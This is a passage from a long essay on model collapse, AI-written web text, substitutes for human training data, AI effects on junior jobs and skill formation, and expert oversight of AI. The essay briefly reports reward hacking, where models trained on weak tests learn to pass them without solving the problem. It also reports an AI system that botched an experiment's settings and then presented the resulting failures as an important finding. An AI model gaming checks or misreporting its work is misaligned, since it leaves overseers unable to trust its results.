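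The standard deviation would then be about 6 cm instead of 10. If the mean stayed the same, the share of people taller than two metres would fall from about one in 740 to about one in three million. People of ordinary height would still be common, so someone who looked quickly at the model's output might notice nothing wrong.

Statisticians can correct the variance estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at its original level, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks to about 36% of that level after 100 rounds. This happens because the errors multiply, so a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the starting value. The average across runs stays level only because a few runs end with a very large variance. The estimated mean also drifts, typically by about 10 cm over 100 rounds.

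Ilia Shumailov and co-authors were the first to formalise model collapse, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). They described it in a 2023 paper and again in *Nature* in 2024. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, it blurs together things that used to be distinct, until its output barely resembles the original data.

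They also trained a small language model, OPT-125M, further on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. The results were milder than the theory might suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the models' error on real text rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. But later models also began to produce text that the first one would never have produced.

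### What happens if developers keep the old data

The bell-curve loop discards all earlier data each round. Developers have no reason to do that, since they still have the old web pages. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors tested adding each round's synthetic data to the existing pool instead of replacing the pool, and found that the error no longer grew without limit.

The mean height shows why. If each round replaces the data, every new fit adds an error of about the same size, so after 100 fits the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first. If each round instead adds 100 heights to the pool, the second batch makes up only half of the pool, the third batch a third, and so on, and each batch's error counts in proportion to its share. The later batches therefore add 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of the first squared error, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that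 first squared error, even though only 1% of the pool is real data by the hundredth round.

This reassurance has limits. Some of the proofs hold only if the amount of AI-generated data does not grow too quickly. If developers train on only a sample of the pool, the error appears to stabilise, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it does. Elvis Dohmatob and co-authors are more pessimistic, arguing that synthetic data does lasting harm unless its share of the training data shrinks almost to nothing.

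Researchers disagree partly because they define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and co-authors read the same graph as evidence that keeping old data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

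Schaeffer and colleagues weighed studies by how closely they match real training, and they predict no catastrophic failure. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but they can't say how much or how quickly. They argue partly from a simple model of collapse in which each round draws a new sample from a list of possible items, and an item that misses one draw can never return. The time until only one item is left grows with the size of the sample. With datasets as large as the web, they argue, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

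Rare items disappear much sooner. If an item is expected to appear once in the next sample, there is about a 37% chance that it won't appear. Facts about a village may be at this risk even when the English language as a whole is safe.

Two later papers refine the conditions for collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should ask how likely a single chain of models is to collapse, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of chains and average them. With the corrected bell curve, for example, the average variance looks healthy even though the variance shrinks in a typical run. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from one another and finds that whether a model collapses depends on whether its data can be traced back to an unstable source. A model trained entirely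 on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data learned only from stable sources.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* concludes that variety among models helps limit collapse, so a web full of text from many developers' models would be better than one dominated by a single model's. But it also cites evidence that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues treat growing datasets as a reason for optimism.

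Most of this research measures how far models drift from the original data, so it effectively assumes that the world stays the same. In the height example, keeping the first 100 measurements protects the model's estimate of how tall people were at the time. If the next generation grows taller, that estimate will stay the same and be wrong. Keeping the archive of human writing protects knowledge of the past in the same way, but it cannot supply what new articles would have recorded if people had written them.

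### How much of the web AI has written

Machine-written text is already common on the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) finds that one in ten pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them, based on a random sample of 10,000 web pages that the Pew Research Center collected in July 2026. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) puts the share above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch. These figures imply that the newer pages made up at most about 30% of the sample, so the overall share will probably keep rising as new pages accumulate, even if AI's share of new pages stays the same.

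Pew relied on an AI detection tool, and Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026) describes a wider set of 500,000 English-language pages from the past five years. Detectors mislabel some human writing as AI-written and some AI writing as human. They also don't measure whether a page contains anything new. A reporter can use AI to turn her own interview notes into an article with new information, while a person can reword a press release without AI and add nothing.

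*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites estimates that 22.5% of the content of computer science abstracts shows signs of AI modification, up from 2.4% before ChatGPT. Newspaper companies also publish AI-generated articles, as McClatchy does on its lifestyle sites.

Cao also describes how more machine-written text could lead to less human writing. Suppose a careful article is worth $100 to an editor and a quick AI-written one $40. If checking catches only half of the quick articles, the editor gains about $30 from checking for each quick article submitted, so a check that costs $40 is not worth making. An editor who stops checking can pay only the average value of what comes in, which is $70 if half the articles are careful. A writer who needs $75 to cover the cost of careful work then gives up. The share of careful articles falls, and so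 does the average payment. Cao calls this "value collapse" and argues that it makes model collapse more likely, because later models would learn from a pool with less human work.

The mechanism is plausible where buyers can't easily judge quality, but Cao's evidence is mostly signs that checking is failing, and it doesn't show how many careful writers have left. A newspaper also has a reason to keep checking if readers subscribe because they trust it, since they are paying for more than one article at a time.

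The share of AI text in training data also differs from its share on the web, because developers choose what to use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much improvements in data selection have helped. They trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times as much computing power, compared with only 3.7 times as much for switching to the 2025 model design.

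The 2019 dataset contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, developers were collecting pages from the whole web and training software to predict which would improve a model. This software can remove a lot of poor text, whether AI or people wrote it. The gains may be smaller for the largest models, which can store more and so are harmed less by mediocre pages. Selecting more carefully from a fixed supply of text can also improve models only up to a point.

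### What developers use instead of public writing

Developers have several other sources of training material, and each suits some subjects better than others.

| Source | How it produces training material | Where it works best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | A model rewrites, explains or extends existing text | Subjects that existing text already covers well | It adds no facts about recent events |
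| Code that a computer can run | A model writes programs, and tests reject those that fail | Programming and data analysis | Tests miss some faults, and someone must decide what the program is for |
| Proofs that a computer can check | Software verifies every step of a formal proof | Mathematics and parts of computer science | A valid proof may answer the wrong question |
| Users' conversations | People correct the model or report whether its advice worked | Everyday problems and faults in new software | Users can be mistaken, and many expect privacy |
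| Commissioned work | Experts write solutions or grade the model's attempts | Law, medicine and other fields that rely on judgement | It is expensive and needs people who are already experts |

Runnable code and checkable proofs are especially valuable because they allow reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model learns from its own output, like the bell curve in the height example, but here a computer rejects failed attempts, whereas nobody compared the artificial heights with a real person. A model can therefore become better than the human examples it started with, provided the check is sound. If the tests are weak, it may learn to pass them without solving the problem.

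Ordinary synthetic data has no such check, so its value depends on the text it is generated from. A model could turn a dense chemistry textbook into a thousand worked exercises, and a later model might learn more from those than from the textbook alone. Patel and Han say AI companies use synthetic data widely, but did not test whether it can replace fresh human text as the supply runs short. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in this stage of training to stall.

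Users' conversations with chatbots could replace some of the training data that volunteer sites used to provide. A programmer who tells a chatbot "that worked" gives roughly the same signal as one who marks an answer as accepted on Stack Overflow. But only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from it, while any developer could train on Stack Overflow's public pages.

Work commissioned from experts is the closest substitute for specialist writing, and AI companies probably spend billions of dollars on it. A few pages showing how a mathematician reached each step of a proof may teach a model more than thousands of forum posts. But these experts learned their fields from teachers, colleagues and published work, so paying them uses existing expertise without necessarily producing more.

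### Coding as a test of the claim

Programming is a test of the claim, because people have almost stopped posting new questions on Stack Overflow, one of the field's main public sources of human writing. If coding models needed a steady supply of such questions and answers, their progress should have slowed by now.

One measure of progress is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. Researchers do this for every word or part of a word in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results, so a lower loss means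 better predictions.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published these figures for the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. The typical (geometric average) probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

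The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, analysed the results for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's models have also improved on this measure over time.

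The slow period held coding models back less than the figures suggest. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

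Other measures suggest that practice on checkable tasks made up for slow progress in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months.

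AI progress sped up in some areas, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks like these. If that explains the result, gains from reinforcement learning may not carry over well to unfamiliar tasks, even within programming.

This evidence refutes the strong version of the claim, that coding models stop improving when people stop posting questions and answers in public. The loss of Stack Overflow may still have done harm, because models might have improved faster with another few million human answers to learn from. The old archive is still available for training, and programmers still publish code, documentation and bug reports elsewhere, so human writing about programming has not disappeared.

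The rapid gains in 2026 may also have had a one-time cause. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. A catch-up that large could hide some damage from poorer data. If gw is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting improvement in training methods would keep it fast.

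The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI's set of test text is small, and a change in how its models split text into pieces may have affected comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability do not show the same break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing at length before they answer, which a measure of next-word prediction would miss.

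Even a perfect measurement on this test would be weak evidence about other subjects. Because code follows rules, a model can learn a lot about an unfamiliar program from other programs that follow the same ones, but training on Python would not help it predict next week's council minutes.

### Skills and records

The substitutes in the table mostly teach skills, such as fixing a program, proving a theorem or drafting a contract. A model can learn these by practising, as long as a computer or a paid expert can reliably tell good attempts from bad ones. This does not require new public writing. A shrinking supply of public text will therefore probably slow progress in these skills only a little, and it may make no noticeable difference in programming and mathematics.

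A model cannot learn about new events by reasoning harder about older text. To record who won an election, what a witness told a court or why a factory closed, someone has to observe the event or ask the people involved, and then write it down. Synthetic data can repeat such a record in many forms but cannot supply a missing one, such as a report linking a cancelled contract to a council vote, a connection only a reporter would have made.

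In most professions, a model needs both feedback on its practice and reports of new facts. It can learn to argue a case from lawyers who grade its attempts, but it has to read new rulings to learn that the law has changed. It can practise reading X-rays with known diagnoses, but it will not learn that a new drug causes a rash until doctors or patients report it. Programming is unusual because a model can often find the new facts itself. If a software update breaks a function, the model can run the function and detect the error without waiting for a programmer to post about it.

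Machines already record some information without a reporter, including share prices, rainfall and changes visible from satellites. AI agents may do more, perhaps by phoning a town clerk to ask how bids for a contract were scored. Like a reporter, such an agent would need sources who are willing to talk to it and a way to tell whether they are lying, and training it on more of its own output would provide neither.

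AI companies could commission records as they commission worked solutions, and this might work well for predictable events such as monthly council meetings. Unexpected discoveries are harder to commission, because a company has to know what it wants, as it does when it pays a mathematician for a proof. Nobody at an AI company would have known to ask for an article about the cancelled waste contract.

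## Whether AI reduces the supply of trained experts

The specialists whom AI companies pay to write solutions and grade a model's attempts were all once beginners. A junior lawyer, for example, might start by checking contracts for missing clauses. A senior colleague marks what she overlooked and explains why it matters. After a few hundred contracts she starts drafting them, and later negotiating them. The simple work gives her many chances to make mistakes and hear about them quickly. It also pays for her training, because the firm can bill clients for it.

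AI could interrupt this process in three ways. Firms might hire fewer beginners because AI does the simple tasks. The beginners they do hire might learn less from each task if AI does the difficult part. And skilled people might get worse at things they no longer practise.

Answer engines mainly affect how much people learn, and they seldom do enough of a job to replace a junior employee. A trainee who gets an explanation in seconds may skip the reading and failed attempts that would have helped her remember it, or she may understand it sooner. But AI tools that write code, draft contracts or mark suspicious patches on scans could cause all three problems.

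### Junior posts

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll company ADP's records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

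The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because young workers already in those jobs became more likely to leave or lose them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Young people's employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves it to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. The education adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach. But exposed and unexposed jobs had followed different paths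 before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The payroll sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it misses any juniors hired by new companies.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work alone narrows the 18-point gap only to 15 points. But the two causes are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate (Journal du Net, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*, 2026).

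A study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by France's central bank in October 2026 in *Generative AI*, found that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ clearly from others in total staff numbers.

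A fall in hiring does not always mean that fewer people are learning a job. Suppose a firm has 100 junior posts and usually loses 20 people a year. If only 15 leave one year, it needs only 15 recruits to fill every post. Hiring has dropped by a quarter, which hurts graduates, but the firm is still training 100 people. The American result is more worrying for the supply of experts because the number of young people in work fell.

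Statistics Canada's results look more reassuring. Its *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew in both AI-exposed and unexposed jobs between November 2022 and December 2025. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became widely available, but in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the decline.

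Researchers at the Bank of Canada found more cause for concern when they compared how often unemployed people found work in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. The Logic reports that the gap grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, while people lost or left jobs at about the same rate in both groups of occupations. The earlier period ended before the pandemic, so some of the increase may have come before ChatGPT's release.

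| Study | Who | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (United States) | People aged 22 to 25 | Number employed | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Bergeaud and colleagues (France) | Young people | Permanent hires | Larger fall in exposed jobs |
| Statistics Canada, January 2026 | Workers in general | Number employed | Growth regardless of exposure |
| Bank of Canada | Unemployed people | Chance of finding work | Much worse in exposed jobs than in others |

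These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the American data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. A study of all Canadian workers could miss a similar problem among the young. The main disagreement is over whether AI caused the weak youth hiring or whether it would have happened anyway in a slow labour market.

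The effects may also be just beginning. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions, and that firms expected it to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

The 19% shortfall covers customer service as well as software development, and few customer service agents were training to judge work in a specialised field, so it does not measure how many future experts are missing. Any shortage would also take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession takes ten years to learn and people then practise it for thirty. If the number of entrants fell permanently by a fifth, the number of experienced people would not change for the first ten years. It would then shrink by about 0.7% a year, and by year twenty it would be down by only about 7%. The delay leaves time to respond but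 also makes the problem easy to ignore.

There is much less data on junior reporters. Statistics Canada (2026) found that jobs in Canada's cultural industries are more likely than other jobs to be exposed to replacement by AI, but also have more potential to benefit from it. These findings concern what AI could do, so they don't show who has lost a job. American newspaper job counts don't show whether beginners or specialists have lost more jobs. Many reporters have traditionally learned the work at small papers, and the surviving ones may have few specialist jobs. For example, an editor with three reporters can hardly keep one at the courthouse long enough to learn how the courts work.

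### Who learns from whom

Even if the number of junior posts stayed the same, automation could change whom juniors learn from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how this could slow the spread of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as an investment banker's sense that something in a financial model is wrong. In Ide's model, everyone spends one period of life as a novice and the next as an expert. Experts run projects made up of routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by novices. A novice who works with an expert ends up with exactly that expert's skill.

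Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert needs four novices to run a project. Only 25 experts can find enough novices, and competition ensures that they are the best 25. If automation reduces the requirement to two novices, 50 experts can run projects. Output rises immediately, and every novice still has a job. But half the novices now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th instead of from the top 25. The next generation of experts is therefore less skilled than it would have been, and it trains the generation after that.

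In the long run, output in the model multiplies by (N − I)^θ each generation. N is the number of routine tasks in a project and I is the number that machines do, so N − I is the number of novices each expert needs. θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, output doubles each generation with four novices per expert (4^0.5 = 2) but grows by only about 41% with two (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). When machines do more of the routine tasks, skills keep improving, but more slowly, and long-run growth stops only if each expert needs no more than one novice.

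Novices would pay to work with the best experts, since better skills would raise their income for the rest of their careers. But they have no savings, and no bank will accept unwritten know-how as security for a loan, so they can offer only unpaid work. As automation makes that work less valuable, the best experts have less reason to train novices and train fewer of them.

AI can also make an expert's skills spread faster. If it saves her enough supervision time to run three projects with two novices each, she trains six people instead of four. Technology that creates new tasks for novices has a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but he has only press reports that some graduates are joining less prestigious firms. Employment totals can't test the model, because the harm it describes can occur without any loss of junior jobs. A test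 would have to follow individual trainees and record whom they worked for.

Better evidence supports the assumption that people learn by working near experts. Ide cites Emanuel and co-authors' 2026 study of a large American company that closed offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

### Learning from each task

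*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps with it. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

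The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, according to InfoQ (2026). It also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check AI-written code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more by solving these errors.

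They also watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
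| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than people who had no assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts used the assistant much as they might use an answer engine, and they seem to have learned about as much as people who searched the web. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

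The experiment lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it cannot show what people would remember a month later. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Beginners might lose more, because they know less, or gain more from the explanations. Shen and Tamkin expect bigger losses with newer tools that write whole programs and need less human involvement.

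Classroom research suggests something similar. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. According to the article, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

Many studies of AI at work cannot settle this question because they measure what people produce while they have access to AI. Shen and Tamkin cite several that found large gains. Call-centre workers resolved 15% more problems, consultants completed 12.2% more tasks, and programmers finished one task 55.5% faster. Less experienced workers usually gained the most. Researchers would have to test the workers without AI to find out whether they had become more skilled.

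In two studies that Shen and Tamkin cite, AI help improved people's work, but the improvement disappeared once they worked without it. Wu and co-authors studied writing tasks such as performance reviews, and Wiles and co-authors studied consultants without a technical background doing data science. The participants had not learned to do the work themselves, but neither result shows that they had become worse at it. Showing harm requires a comparison with people who practised without AI, as in the Trio experiment, or with the same people's performance before AI arrived.

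### Losing skills already held

Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors made that second kind of comparison in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After AI was introduced, they still did some examinations without it, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before its introduction.

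Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the rate fell because the doctors had become less observant, they missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

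The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so another change during the same period may explain the drop. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. A drop within three months looks more like a lapse in attention than a loss of knowledge, and attention might recover quickly if doctors regularly worked without AI. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then test both groups without it at intervals over a year or more.

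Evidence from other professions is weaker. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which frequent AI users scored worse on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike thinking problems through use AI more. They also cite a 2024 paper by Macnamara and co-authors, which raises the possibility that experts' skills decline without their noticing. That would be most likely where AI is usually right, since people would seldom have to work without it or correct it.

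### AI as a teacher

The best evidence that AI can build lasting skill comes from the call-centre study, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025). The software was trained on past conversations, including those of the most effective agents, and suggested replies to agents as they worked. During outages, agents who had been using it still performed better than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned some of the best agents' habits from its suggestions.

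This challenges Ide's assumption that tacit knowledge passes only through working with an expert. But customer support is a favourable case, because agents handle similar problems many times a day and soon find out whether a reply worked. A judge's sense of when a witness is lying, or a reporter's sense of which official to phone, leaves much less of a record for software to learn from.

AI tutoring could help trainees most where they have nobody to learn from. A new reporter at a newspaper with three staff can repeatedly ask a chatbot how to read a bankruptcy filing without embarrassment. Programmers once got similar help from strangers on Stack Exchange, where fewer newcomers now stay. A chatbot can also set exercises and correct them, so a trainee could practise on many more old cases than she would once have met in the same time. She would still need someone to notice if the chatbot taught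 her something wrong.

New kinds of expertise may also replace some of the old. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation for bookkeeping and tax strategy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work. Someone who learns to direct and check AI systems may eventually judge contracts well without having drafted hundreds by hand, though it is unclear how much of the old practice they can skip. The Trio experiment suggests that people who never have to fix errors themselves are worse at finding them, but a firm could have its trainees do some tasks without AI and treat the lost time as a training cost.

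## How far oversight of AI depends on domain experts

The more AI oversight relies on checks that only experts can do, the more a shortage of experts would weaken it. During training, experts write examples for the model to learn from and grade its attempts. Before release, they write test questions and decide which answers count as right. Once the model is in use, radiologists sign reports it drafted, and lawyers file its briefs under their own names. Regulators and auditors need experts too. If a company says its model can't help anyone make a dangerous virus, an official who knows no biology can't tell whether the tests behind that claim were any good.

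Companies can buy much of the early work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, made with 14 specialised suppliers. Mercor uses its own network of experts to build the tests in its *APEX Benchmarks*, which cover law, banking, consulting and medicine. The demand is for commercially important fields. GDPx's makers chose the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact and left out government, so the test won't show whether a model can summarise a council meeting.

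### Physics tests and their answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, usually with an official answer to each. The benchmark in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from 32 contributors. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their own papers so that nobody could look up the answer. One spent about a day reworking a five-dimensional gravity problem in four dimensions.

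OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for an average of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right in every one of those cases.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found similar problems on a larger scale. Thirty-nine faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, reviewed questions from six widely used physics benchmarks and traced the cause of 308 apparent model errors. Only 19 were real model errors. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grading software had rejected a correct answer. For example, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. This equals the official answer, √6P/18, but the software gave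 no credit because the formulas looked different.

On CritPt, the hardest of the six benchmarks, the best model's score rose from 32% to 87.5% after the audit, though on a smaller set of questions. Faulty answer keys can also do harm during training, because a developer who uses them penalises a model for correct answers. The problem is probably not limited to physics. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks; it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked enough information about the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

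Both physics teams relied heavily on disagreement to find errors. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts when Astra's answer differed from theirs. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions that the model had supposedly got wrong every time. If an expert and a model make the same mistake, neither method reveals it. Shared mistakes may become more common as experts use AI to work out their own answers, which some TheoPhysEval contributors did.

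### Work that only people can grade

Most professional work has no single right answer to check against. Epoch AI therefore tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026, the best two of six models met 65% of those standards on average. They still count this as a failure, because a person has to find and fix each mistake.

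Some of those mistakes would be hard for a non-specialist to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models under test so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap that doesn't appear on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, where the two roughly tie. The result rests on one organisation's taste, however, and another employer might accept a chart that Epoch considers cluttered. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates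 that step.

Physicists still have to choose which problems are worth solving. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI systems asked for new problems focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting, though they couldn't measure this. Ansari and colleagues used AI systems to work on several open problems in theoretical physics and did not fully solve any.

### Papers whose authors may not understand them

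The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or the solution. An author who does this may be unable to answer questions about the work, leaving reviewers to judge the paper without help from anyone who knows why the argument works.

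There are also far more papers. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, the 99 members would each read about 50, compared with about 24 if a committee of the same size had handled 800 papers. In practice, outside reviewers do some of the reading.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions, and STOC requires all listed authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers can use AI to check proofs and earlier work, but the committee expects AI to "support, not replace, their judgment".

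The committee calls these rules experiments. The video may be easy to get around, because authors can use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and nobody can ask questions during a recording. An author with a good script could probably explain a proof for 20 minutes without being able to say what would happen if one assumption changed. A live interview would test that understanding better but would take more of the reviewers' time.

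### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest substitute for expert checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

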